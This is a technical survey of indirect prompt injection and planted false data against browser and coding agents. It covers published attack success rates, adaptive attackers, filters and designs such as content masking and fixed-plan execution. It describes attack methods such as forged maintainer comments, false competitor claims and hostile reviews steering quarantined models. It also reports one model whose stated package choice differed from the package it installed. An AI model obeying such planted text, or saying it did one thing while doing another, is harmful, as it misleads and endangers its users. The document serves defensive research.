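The researchers class this as indirect prompt injection, although it is closer to planted false data. It differs from an ordinary fake review because it misleads the model about who supplied the information as well as whether it is true.

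The buying attack worked on Claude's Chrome extension, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. Claude's extension asked the user to confirm the click but did not show which button it was about to press. A related attack worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The user told the agent to apply only a fix from a project's maintainer, but a stranger's GitHub comment contained what looked like a separate comment by the maintainer.

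Older injection attacks on databases and browsers need exact punctuation because an ordinary program reads the input. A language model can be fooled by text that only resembles the correct format. With GPT-5.2, fake page elements with the wrong brackets worked in 20% to 53% of tests, and correctly formatted ones worked every time. The usual remedy of altering a few special characters in users' posts therefore gives poor protection.

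In tests of the models without a full agent around them, attacks on web page data succeeded between 33.3% and 100% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did best, while every attack succeeded against GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 was then tested with tools in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Agent data injection succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attacks there, compared with 0.2% of 935 attacks that used planted instructions.

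That contrast is strong evidence that resistance to planted instructions doesn't carry over to forged data. It is weaker evidence about browsing, because AgentDojo's tasks use structured data such as emails and bank records rather than live web pages. The attacker also has to know the harness's format and predict the right element number. In all three vulnerable products the numbers ran in sequence, so they were fairly easy to predict.

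Giving elements random labels is an easy way to reduce this weakness. ChatGPT Atlas does this, and it resisted the buying attack because a reviewer can't guess the labels. In the tests on web page data, random labels cut the success rate to zero unless the attacker guessed correctly. They helped less in AgentDojo, where the rate fell from 49.1% to 28.7%. There, an attacker could still add a false entry to a list, such as an extra payment in a bank history, and the agent would include it in the total.

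A filter trained to spot planted instructions caught none of the 108 attacks. Only a strict version of CaMeL, a system that tracks where each piece of data came from, stopped them all, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

### A seller's claim about a rival

A seller can mislead an agent without forging anything. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) studies an attacker who can write only the description in its own catalogue entry. In the main example, a coding agent has to choose between two software packages, and one publisher falsely states that the rival package is no longer being developed and that its own package is the successor. The entry appears under the publisher's real account and contains no hidden text or instruction.

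In one case, the agent installed the attacker's package even though the honest one had been updated 14 months more recently and had 69 times as many downloads. Across 90 such choices, the false sentence led Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to choose the attacker's package every time and the open model gpt-oss-120b to choose it 73.3% of the time. Without the sentence, neither model chose the attacker's package.

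Results varied widely between models. When the agent had to call an installation tool, GPT-5.5 never chose the attacker's package in 72 attempts, while Claude Opus 5 chose it in 43. Across 13 other models, the attack's average success rate was 50.7%. A model's stated choice also doesn't always match the package it installs. With gpt-oss-120b, the two differed in 26.4% of cases.

The attack's success depends partly on whether the agent can check the claim. Louck and colleagues also tried it on Amazon product listings, where the user wanted the product with the better star rating. It worked only 3.4% to 6.8% of the time, presumably because the agent could read the ratings. In another team's shopping scenarios, the seller claimed that a rival product had been discontinued, and the listings had no field to check this against. The same model changed its choice in 52% of those cases.

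However, the attack can work even when the agent can check the facts. When the user asked for the more recently updated package, the attack on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite still worked in 45 of 72 cases. In one reply, the model gave both dates correctly, then installed the older package because its description said it was the successor.

The researchers rewrote each description as a quotation from its publisher, so that the model knew who was speaking, but the attack still worked in all 72 cases. A warning that nobody had verified these statements reduced the number of successful attacks to 51. They then marked the false sentence itself with a note that it must not affect the choice, and only three attacks succeeded. In those cases, the model treated the note as an official warning about the honest package.

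The most effective defence looks for product descriptions that make a claim about a competitor's product, whether or not the claim is true. It deletes the sentence containing the claim and lets the agent choose again. Detecting these claims is much easier than checking facts, because the catalogue already records who published each entry. On the two main models, the defence stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had otherwise worked. On the 13 further models, 10.3% of the attacks that had otherwise worked still did. The defence changed none of 348 honest choices on gpt-oss-120b, the only model used in that test.

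The rule can hurt honest sellers, since it also flags a truthful statement that one product is faster than another. Such comparisons were rare in the sample, and the system flagged only 0.9% of 645 honest pairs. More seriously, the rule still lets sellers lie about their own products. It would also do little about the invented dating app on Reddit, because a forum has no record of which commenter works for which company.

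## How well trained resistance and filters hold up

Developers protect most agents against hostile text by training the model to ignore instructions from web pages and by adding separate filters that look for such instructions or the actions they lead to. Both protections have improved a lot since 2025, but neither is guaranteed to work, and the published success rates are easy to misread.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

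Developers train models to give an instruction authority according to its source. In this *instruction hierarchy*, the system prompt outranks the user, and both outrank anything a tool returns, including web pages. The training examples contain conflicts between these levels. A user might ask for the price of a room while the page contains an instruction to email the user's contacts. Training rewards the model for reporting the price and sending no email.

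The model can't disregard the page, though. It needs the price, and it may have to follow the page's directions to choose a date before it can book the room. So it has to learn to judge which directions serve the user's request. Tags that mark where text came from only partly help, since Ye and colleagues found that models also rely heavily on how the text sounds.

Adversarial training adds attacks to a model's training examples. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated system to write injections that tried to extract sensitive information in realistic scenarios, then trained Gemini further on these scenarios to answer the user's original request.

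SecurityWeek reports how this training affected Tree of Attacks with Pruning, an attack that needs no knowledge of the model's inner workings. The attack generates candidate injections, tries them on the model, drops the failures and keeps refining the promising ones. In an email scenario, its success rate fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. Those models are now old, but the result shows that training can greatly reduce an attack's success rate and still leave it working more than half the time.

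Developers have to keep repeating the process as new attacks appear. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google collects attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, then generates many variants of each. Google trains its detectors on some variants and tests them on the rest, so a detector can't score well just by memorising examples. But the test variants come from the same known attacks as the training variants, so a good score is weaker evidence that the detector will catch a new kind of attack.

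### Filters on the way in and on the way out

A filter can check a page before the model acts on it, or check the action the model proposes. Anthropic does both in some products. Its *probes* inspect whatever a tool returns and flag content that looks like a planted instruction. A setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. In the Porto example, a probe might flag the sentence about card details, and if it didn't, the classifier might still stop the agent from sending the details to an unknown address.

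Google likewise combines classifiers for incoming content with later measures, such as removing suspicious web addresses from answers and asking the user to confirm an action. *BrowseSafe* (2025), which Nikolić and colleagues cite, studies prompt injection in browser agents and also proposes layered defences.

A second layer helps less if it misses the same attacks as the first. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when the misses are unrelated, and 10% when both layers miss the same attacks. Anthropic argues that its two layers fail independently because one acts on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions. That is plausible for crude attacks, but a page that makes a harmful step look like a normal part of the task could fool both. Zenity Labs got past four checks in ChatGPT Atlas partly by doing this.

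### The figures developers publish

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, includes a browsing test with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each. The researchers chose scenarios in which the agent always sees the attack, so exposure is 1. A program checked whether the attack achieved its goal. The table shows the results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it acts.

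| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with any success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |

Mythos 5 was one of Anthropic's most capable models, yet attacks on it succeeded about 30 times as often as attacks on the smaller Sonnet 5. General ability is therefore a poor guide to resistance. The filters removed nearly all of the difference between the models.

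The test ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that always uses at least the probes. The rates in the first column therefore never apply to its users, and those in the last column apply only to users who turn on auto mode. The Opus 5 card gives no browsing rate for the probes alone. In a separate test of agents that operate a graphical interface, the probes cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 0.54% to 0.25%.

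According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, the attackers in the browsing test developed their attacks against the older Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on newer models. Anthropic calls the test adaptive, but the attackers did not adapt to Opus 5. An attacker who practised on the current model with its safeguards on might do better.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios also leaves room for some risk. Suppose the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent might meet, and 2.3% of all such attacks could get through. The chance of seeing none in the test would be

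$$(1 - 0.023)^{129} \approx 0.05$$

The result is good evidence that the failure rate isn't much above 2%, but it can't distinguish 1% from zero. Repeated attempts at the same scenario tend to have the same outcome, so the 1,290 attempts don't make the evidence ten times stronger.

Newer models seem to have improved further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, though such a comparison doesn't show how often attacks still succeed.

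### Comparing companies

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs a benchmark that tests models from several developers. It collects attacks from public competitions, keeps those that work on many models, and tries them on models that weren't in the competitions. The scenarios include coding, tool use and operating a graphical interface, which are similar to web browsing but not the same. Anthropic reported the figures below in its Fable 5.1 card. They give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

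| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not given | 9.2% |

Most other companies' models scored between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts. In an earlier version of the benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar weakness in OpenAI's own tests, where attacks through tools and external content succeeded more often than those typed into the chat.

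These comparisons aren't entirely even. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection, while other companies' models may have had some. If so, Anthropic's lead would look smaller than it is. But the results come from a document in which Anthropic presents its own product.

Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0% in its own card to 4.8% in this one, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the test. The rise came from the changed test rather than a weaker model, so even a rate from a few months earlier can be out of date.

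Graphical interfaces are still a weak point. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time in graphical computer use, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's larger models against adaptive attackers, but did worse than Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly in graphical computer use.

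### When the attacker adapts

Testing a model on a fixed set of attacks can make it look safer than it is, because its developer may have trained it on similar attacks. Anthropic calls this a false sense of security and cites *The attacker moves second* (2025), in which Nasr and colleagues used stronger adaptive attacks to get past defences against prompt injection. Nikolić and colleagues draw on the same paper to argue that adaptive attacks reliably beat any defence that lacks a formal guarantee.

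In Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, attackers had a 0.3% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts at coding tasks. Gray Swan also trains an automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gives it 200 attempts per scenario. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of Shade's attempts succeeded, and it succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic's probes reduced this to 2.05% of attempts and 18 scenarios.

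These tests differ in more than adaptation. Shade had many more attempts, the scenarios were different, and Fable 5.1 doesn't always answer coding requests itself. When a filter for dangerous cybersecurity or biology requests is triggered, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over. Shade had done well against Opus 4.8 in an earlier round, so the filter may have increased the risk from prompt injection. Anthropic found no such effect on the fixed benchmark, where about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs went to the older model.

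Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* says that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is. In one of Google's own attacks, a second model suggests injections and receives a probability score from the target after each try. Most criminals would have less information, but the test gives a better idea than weaker attacks of what a well-equipped attacker could do.

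Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real life, since attackers usually don't know the target's exact set-up and they risk detection each time they try. The argument is good when the target is one company's private system, but weaker when it is a popular browser agent, which an attacker can install and test on their own computer.

### What a one per cent success rate means

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a browsing test of Claude Opus 4.5 in which an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts at each scenario. The attacker's success rate was 8.0% against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Anthropic warned that even 1% was a meaningful risk.

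A small rate can add up over many exposures. If each hostile page has a 1% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 pages succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 0.63$$

In practice, the outcomes of repeated attempts usually aren't independent. In Gray Swan's earlier tests of Opus 4.5, as reported by The Decoder, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% within ten attempts and more than 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, because some attacks keep failing however often the attacker tries.

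The browsing test of Opus 5 shows the same clustering. Attackers succeeded at least once in 11 of the 129 scenarios, and more than 40% of the attempts in those 11 worked. If the overall success rate of 3.70% had applied equally to every attempt, attackers would have succeeded at least once in about 40 scenarios. In the graphical interface test, all successful attempts came from one of the 14 scenarios.

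If attacks from some of the varied hostile pages a user meets tend to succeed or fail together, the 63% figure overestimates that user's chance of at least one successful attack. The average is still one successful attack per 100 exposures. This clustering helps an attacker who can practise, because an injection that has worked once will probably work again on other people's agents.

Few users would encounter 100 hostile pages soon. At the rate in the October 2025 crawl, an agent would have to read about 12 million random pages to encounter 100 with a known injection. A company that runs thousands of agents could reach that total, and so could the combined users of a popular browser. The average is a poor guide to the risk for a user whose agent reads one well-placed hostile page.

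### Why most alarms would be false

The rarity of injections creates a different problem for filters. Suppose a detector catches every known injection and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless pages. In the crawl that Khodayari and colleagues searched, about one page in 124,000 had an injection. For every 124,000 pages, the detector would therefore raise one correct alarm and about 124 false ones:

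$$P(\text{injection} \mid \text{alarm}) \approx \frac{1}{1 + 124} = 0.8\%$$

For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about one in 124,000. Even the correct alarms would often be for pranks or requests not to copy a site's text.

The same detector would be much more useful where injections are common. About 1% of the résumés in the study of hiring software contained one. At that rate, the detector would flag ten real cases and about one harmless résumé in every 1,000, so roughly 91% of its alarms would be correct. A filter's accuracy figure therefore means little without an estimate of how common injections are in the text it will screen.

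How the harness responds to an alarm also matters. If it silently drops a flagged page, the user loses one harmless page in 1,000, which seems a small loss. If it asks the user to decide, an agent that reads 50 pages per task would interrupt about one task in 20, almost always because of a false alarm. Users would probably learn to click through the warnings, including the correct ones.

Real detectors do worse than the one in this example, especially on honest text about attacks. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested a four-stage filter for material that an agent saves to its memory. The filter caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless texts chosen because they contained suspicious-looking words. Other detectors tested flagged about ten times as many of those texts. An agent helping someone research computer security could lose many useful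 pages to such false alarms.

### False statements with nothing to detect

Karunanidhi mainly studied planted false data, adding false statements to the stored history in LongMemEval, a benchmark that asks an assistant questions about its past conversations. In one example, the user has 20 playlists on Spotify, and a false memory gives the number as 15. A language model wrote these statements in one pass, with no attempt to fool the filter.

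False statements made up 1.2% of the memory but reduced the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%. The filter rejected none of the 360 false memories, although it had caught most planted instructions. Karunanidhi argues that a better filter of the same kind wouldn't help much, because nothing in the text of a false memory shows that it is wrong. To detect the error, a filter would need another source for the answer.

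The system's second defence was to prefer memories from trusted sources. It ranked each memory by a weighted sum of its similarity to the question, $s$, and the trust given to its source, $t$:

$$\text{score} = w_s s + w_t t$$

With the original weights, trust could outweigh a similarity gap of at most 0.175. The false memories gained 0.32 in similarity because their wording resembled the questions, so they still ranked first and the defence made no measurable difference.

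Giving trust more weight in the ranking helped when the answers were in trusted memories, raising accuracy from 32% to 70% in a test where most untrusted memories were harmless. But when the true answers came from untrusted sources, the ranking excluded them for all 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%.

This last case matters most for web research, since nearly everything an agent learns from the web comes from outside sources. A penalty strong enough to stop a determined liar may also shut out the page with the right answer. Karunanidhi suggests reserving some space for each kind of source instead of lowering scores, but hasn't built such a system.

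The experiment favours the attacker in some ways. The attacker knew which questions to expect and could write directly to memory, in the form of earlier conversations between the user and the assistant. An ordinary web page might not reach memory in that form. Karunanidhi tested only one memory system, the researcher's own. However, the attack did not use trial and error, and an attacker who refined the wording could do more damage.

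### Testing for each kind of source

Most published tests report a single success rate for planted text, regardless of who could have placed it. A test that reflected the attacker's actual position would be different for each type of source.

An attacker who owns a site can practise offline on the agent that victims use, change one sentence at a time and publish only the version that works. Because the attacker can also cloak the page, a filter has to check the exact text that the model receives, as Anthropic's probes do, not a separately fetched copy. A realistic test should also let the site lead the agent through several pages, since Xu and colleagues found that earlier correct advice made a harmful step much more likely to succeed.

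An intruder can practise on a copy of the breached page before changing the real one. A test of this case should use an address the agent or its user already trusts and leave most of the page unchanged. It should include small factual changes, such as a different bank account number, because a filter that looks for planted instructions could pass every ordinary test and still miss such changes.

A commenter can practise on a copy too, but length limits, moderators and newer comments may keep the injection from reaching an agent. A test that puts a long injection directly into the agent's context measures the model's resistance but leaves out these obstacles. The better measure for comments is the share of realistic posts that reach an agent and then succeed. A high success rate in a direct test is still worth reducing, because some comments will stay near the top of a popular page.

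### Allow-lists and reputation scores

Developers can also limit which sites an agent reads, either with an allow-list or with a score for each site's reputation.

| | Attacker-owned | Compromised | Attacker-influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | Blocks sites that nobody has approved | No help if the honest site is on the list | No help if the platform is on the list |
| Reputation score | Catches many new or reported domains | Little help until someone reports the breach | Rates the platform, not the person who wrote the text |
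| Main cost to the user | Loses small and new honest sites | May lose the whole site after a report | Loses useful posts if the platform is blocked |

Both methods work best against a newly registered fake site. They work less well against an owner who buys an old domain with a good history, or a real business that plants instructions on its own pages. A strict minimum score also has much the same weakness as the ranking in Karunanidhi's study, because a minimum high enough to exclude every fake hotel will probably also exclude some small, honest hotels with few visitors and links.

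For compromised and attacker-influenced sources, a score for the whole site is too coarse. A breach may change one line on a good page, and a hostile review may appear among hundreds of honest ones. Lowering the site's score would reduce trust in all of its content, but the planted text would get through if the score stayed the same. A reviewer's account history could be more informative, but an agent often can't see it, and an attacker can buy or take over an old account.

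A list can still reduce harm if it limits where an agent may send information as well as what it may read, as the list of approved destinations did in the experiment by Lan and colleagues.

### Whether developers think they can solve it

OpenAI has called prompt injection an open challenge for agent security. According to The Decoder, the company acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Gavish writes that it isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from, and when Anthropic published the Opus 4.5 results, it said that no browser agent was immune.

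These statements are compatible with the 0% for Opus 5 in auto mode, because that result covers a limited set of attacks developed against an older model. Attack success rates have fallen far enough to make many crude attacks unprofitable. But for an agent that can spend money or read private email, it still matters what happens when both the model and its filters fail.

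## Designs that limit what untrusted text can do

When an attack gets past both the model and its filters, the harm depends on what the rest of the system allows. Several recent designs limit that harm on the assumption that an attacker may gain control of any model that reads hostile text. Nikolić and colleagues go furthest, treating everything a model outputs as the attacker's choice once the attacker's text enters its context. A design that is safe under this assumption stays safe against better injections, whereas adaptive attackers keep finding ways past filters.

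Most of these designs divide the work between two models. One plans and acts but never sees untrusted text. The other reads that text, but has no tools and can return only a narrow kind of answer. Willison described an early version in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern.

### Control flow and data flow

A program's *control flow* is the sequence of actions it takes, and its *data flow* is which values those actions use. In the Porto booking, the control flow is to search, compare, book and pay. The data includes the dates, the prices and the name of the chosen hotel.

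Control-flow hijacking changes the steps a system takes. Piet and colleagues compare it to running arbitrary code on someone else's computer. Outcome manipulation changes only the data, and they compare it to altering one value in a program that otherwise runs as written.

A value can also decide which of two permitted paths the agent takes. Suppose the plan is to book a hotel if its guests call it quiet and to keep looking if they don't. A false answer that they call it quiet then leads to a payment, although the attacker still can't add a step to the plan.

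### Replacing strangers' text with placeholders

Nikolić and colleagues published Untrusted Content Masking in July 2026. It works as follows:

1. The site's owner marks every element that holds other people's text. The researchers needed 15 to 30 rules per site to cover these elements on GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit.
2. When the page loads, a script hides the marked text and shows a labelled placeholder instead, such as "review:2". It does the same for anything that loads later.
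3. The agent receives the page with the site's own text, menus and buttons intact.
4. If the agent needs something from a review, it names the placeholder, asks a question and chooses the form of the answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal number, a date, or one option from a fixed list.
5. A separate *quarantined model* reads that one review and answers. The software passes on the answer only if it has the right form, and discards the model's reasoning.

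The agent can ask at most five questions about each element, and a list can have at most ten options. These limits make it hard for the agent to reconstruct a hidden sentence letter by letter, which would bring the injection back into its context.

Some tasks require the hidden text itself, such as a contributor's email address. For these tasks, the agent must declare the task unsolvable before it can request free text. The user sees the question, the hidden content and the proposed answer, and can approve, edit or reject the answer.

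### What masking costs and what it stops

The researchers built ten websites, including a bank, a job board and an email service, and wrote ten tasks for each. Half the tasks, such as filtering products by size, needed only the site's own content. The other half needed contributed text. In one of these, the agent had to find a shop's account number among past payments and send the shop $100.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well with masking as without it. Masking raised the typical cost of a task by 5% to 84%. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, which the researchers attribute to agents having less clutter to read.

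These sites suited the method because the researchers had built them to keep the owner's text clearly separate from everyone else's. GitLab, a real application, was a harder test with 41 kinds of task. The agents still solved most of them, but models gave up on four kinds that needed names, email addresses or the contents of files. When the user could approve free text, the agents did as well as unprotected ones.

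The researchers tested attacks using the WASP benchmark's 12 attack goals, such as deleting a project. The original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so the researchers strengthened them. They changed the user's task so that the agent had to read the hostile text before replying, and had another model revise attacks that failed. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an unprotected agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, 8% with a warning in its instructions, and never with masking.

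The zero attack success rate would be weak evidence by itself, because there were so few attacks and the starting rate was already low. The better reason to trust masking is that the hostile text never reached the agent, but this holds only if the labels are correct. With one element mislabelled, masking did only about as well as the written warning.

Many owners will not label their pages, so the researchers also tried to infer the labels. They removed all the text from a page, leaving only its structure and the length of each passage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then used the remaining tags and class names to guess which parts held contributed content. An injection in the text can't influence these guesses because the model doesn't see the text.

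Compared with the researchers' own labels, the model missed no types of contributed element on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 11% on GitLab. It also masked some types that were safe to show, which makes the agent less useful but no less secure. These results are good for an automatic method, but the guarantee fails if the model misses even one type of element where an attacker can enter text.

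### A hostile review on a masked page

Suppose a user wants a quiet room in Porto, and the agent is using a large booking site that masks its reviews. The agent decides to accept a hotel if at least 60% of its reviews call it quiet. It asks the quarantined model the same yes-or-no question about each review.

One review contains an instruction to send the guest's card details to an outside address. The theft fails even if the instruction takes full control of the quarantined model, because that model has no card details and no browser, and the software accepts only a yes or a no from it.

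Now suppose the attacker writes a review that tells the model to answer "yes" to every question. The answer has the right form, so the agent accepts it, although no guest has said that the room was quiet. If 11 of the hotel's 20 genuine reviews call it quiet, the true share is 55%. Adding hostile reviews changes the result like this:

| Hostile reviews added | "Yes" answers | Share | Agent's decision |
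|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 of 20 | 55% | Reject |
| 1 | 12 of 21 | 57% | Reject |
| 2 | 13 of 22 | 59% | Reject |
| 3 | 14 of 23 | 61% | Book |

The quarantined model reads each review separately, so an instruction in one can't change its answers about the others. Three ordinary fake reviews praising the silence would have had the same effect. With masking, then, this attacker has no more power than someone who posts fake reviews, which is a problem booking sites already have.

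A single false answer can have a greater effect when the agent relies on it alone. On Booking.com, for example, a hotel's own description counts as contributed text. If the agent asks whether the description offers free cancellation, one false "yes" could determine which hotel it books.

Nikolić and colleagues found a similar weakness on GitLab by assuming an attacker who could choose every answer. In one example, the user wants to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The agent can't see the project names, so it asks about each project in turn and acts on the first "yes". An attacker's project near the top of the list could therefore receive the invitation instead. They suggest asking about every project and treating two positive answers as a sign of tampering. This would work when only one project should match, but not when choosing a hotel with free cancellation, because several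 hotels may truthfully offer it.

### Plans written before any page is read

With masking, the agent still chooses each step after it receives the answers. Piet and colleagues, in a May 2026 proposal, want it to settle the whole plan first. A model writes a program using only the user's request and a description of the site's functions, and an interpreter then runs the program. The researchers first called this *plan-then-execute* and now call it *compile-and-execute*. A program for the Porto booking might look like this:

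```
rooms = search_rooms("Porto", nights=2, max_price=150)
for room in sort_by_price(rooms):
    quiet = share_of_yes(get_reviews(room), "Was it quiet?")
    if quiet >= 0.6:
        book(room)
        stop
```

A quarantined model answers the question about each review. A hostile review can change the value of `quiet`, and therefore which room the program books. It can't make the program send an email, because no line does that and the interpreter doesn't run any new code. A security tool can also inspect all of the code before the program reads any untrusted content, which is impossible when an agent decides what to do one page at a time.

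This approach needs a typed interface to each site, meaning a list of functions with exact descriptions of what each one accepts, returns and does. With ordinary browser actions, a click in the same place might open a product on one page and delete it on another, so a model can't plan a series of clicks without seeing the pages.

Few sites offer a complete interface of this kind. Developers can build one by writing functions that operate a site's buttons, but they have to update it when the site changes. If they use a language model that looks at live pages to help write the functions, a planted comment could lead the model to hide a harmful action inside one, such as `get_reviews`. Every later program that used that function would carry out the action. Piet and colleagues therefore want people or analysis tools to check generated functions before use, but say that doing this for many sites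 is an unsolved problem.

Six annotators examined 860 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of shops, forums and other sites, to estimate how many would suit the approach. They judged that a fixed program could do 81% of the tasks without calling a model while it ran, and the other 19% with help from a quarantined model. They found no task that needed a new plan partway through.

These figures show what might be possible, because the annotators assumed a complete interface for every site and nobody ran an agent. The real interface of WebArena's forum supports only 33% of the forum's tasks. WebArena also lacks the tasks least suited to fixed plans, such as reading the user's emails and following whatever instructions they contain, where the agent can't know the steps in advance. A developer also can't prepare interfaces for forty small hotels that the agent hasn't found yet.

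A typed interface can carry malicious text. WebMCP, for example, lets websites offer functions directly to agents. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* reports Google's warning that an attacker can put instructions in a function's name or description, and that a legitimate function can return malicious comments. A fixed program handles the comments well because they arrive after the plan is finished. The descriptions are harder to handle because the planning model has to read them before it plans, so a malicious site that writes its own descriptions could influence the plan from the start.

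### A new program for every step

A fixed plan can also go wrong when an agent has to find buttons on a screen. CaMeL-CUA, an earlier system, writes one program for the whole task and uses a second model to locate each button. When Choudhary and colleagues tested it on a task to upvote a forum post, they planted content that misled the second model about the button's location. In four of five runs, the agent downvoted a different post even though the program ran as written.

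Secure-CUA, published in October 2026, protects both how an agent chooses an action and how it finds the button to click. At each step, the system masks the untrusted parts of the page, and its main model writes a short program for the next action only. The program specifies which questions to ask about the masked text and how each answer may affect the action. A quarantined model answers those questions. Another model finds the right button on the masked page, so a hostile advertisement can't mislead it.

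In the notation that divides a page into a trusted part $o_t^{\mathsf{T}}$ and an untrusted part $o_t^{\mathsf{U}}$, two functions produce the action $a_t$:

$$z_t = r_t(o_t^{\mathsf{U}}), \qquad a_t = g_t(o_t^{\mathsf{T}}, z_t)$$

The function $r_t$ determines what information, $z_t$, may leave the untrusted part, and $g_t$ determines what the agent may do with it. The main model fixes both functions before the system reads any untrusted text, so hostile text can therefore change $z_t$ but not the functions. Under Untrusted Content Masking, by contrast, the main model receives each answer and can then decide how it affects the next step.

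Secure-CUA can also move text that its main model never sees. For example, a shop's owner might ask the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field, when the review contains an instruction to paste it into the Title field. The program refers to the review by a symbol, and the system selects the Description field before inserting the review's text, so the instruction ends up there as harmless text.

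Untrusted Content Masking requires the user to approve each free-text answer before the agent receives it. That could mean many approvals, since Secure-CUA's agents asked an average of 11 questions per task, and 47.6% of the questions, or about five per task, required free text.

Choudhary and colleagues ran 400 WebArena tasks five times with each of three models, for a total of 6,000 runs. The table shows the averages. The unprotected agent's time is an average of the study's separate results for each site and model.

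| System | Tasks completed | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agent | 55.12% | About 141 seconds |
| Secure-CUA | 53.55% | 426 seconds |
| CaMeL-CUA | 13.17% | 408 seconds |

So the main drawback of Secure-CUA is the extra time it takes. The average loss in completed tasks is small, but results vary widely. On a shop's administration pages, Gemini 3.8 Flash's completion rate was 20.4 percentage points higher with Secure-CUA than without it, perhaps because each model had less to read. In its worst setting, Claude Opus 5's completion rate was 13.4 points lower with Secure-CUA.

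These runs contained no attacks, so they measure usefulness, not security. The evidence for security is a mathematical proof, which assumes that the labelling rules, written by hand by the researchers, give every piece of hostile text the right label. The proof also doesn't cover whether the quarantined model's answers are true, so a false "yes" about a quiet room could still lead to the wrong booking.

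### Chrome's limits on sites and actions

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the different approach Google took for the agent in its Chrome browser. Chrome's planning model does read untrusted pages, so Google assumes that an injection may sometimes succeed and restricts what the model can do afterwards.

One restriction limits which sites, or more precisely which *origins*, an agent can use. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address. A gating function that receives no web content selects the origins relevant to the task and sorts them into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. An agent booking a room might read a travel guide and act on a booking site, but have no access to the user's bank. Content from unrelated sites embedded in the page, such as advertisements, should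 never reach the model. Chrome also limits web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an attacker could otherwise hide private data in an address.

Chrome has a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks each proposed action against the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but not the page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. If an agent booking a hotel tries to change the user's email settings, the critic should reject the action. But a €140 payment to a hotel in Porto fits the goal even if a malicious review led the agent to choose that hotel. The critic therefore protects control flow better than data flow, and because it is a model, it can also misjudge an action.

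The first version of Chrome's site limits was simpler than the full design, tracking only the origins where the agent could act and keeping no separate list of those it could read. In January and February 2026, the University of Washington team found that Gemini in Chrome read embedded pages from other origins. The team also found it unclear how Chrome decides which sites are relevant and whether hostile input could affect that decision. The team mostly asked Gemini for summaries and answers about a page, so the results may not show how the limits work when the agent carries out a longer task.

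Google's feature for such tasks, auto browse, had launched by April 2026. *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported that Google was adjusting its protections based on real use. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) described the same main protections and said that Chrome's history now marks pages the agent opened in the background. It did not mention a separate list of read-only sites, so it is unclear whether Google has added one.

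Google also tests auto browse on a simulated web of thousands of artificial sites, according to its *Mirror Dimension for Agents*. The agent reaches these sites through the addresses of real ones. Google uses real addresses mainly because agents may behave differently if they suspect a test. They also make the simulation suitable for testing breaches, since Google can plant an injection on what looks to the agent like a well-known site at its correct address.

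### Tracking where data came from

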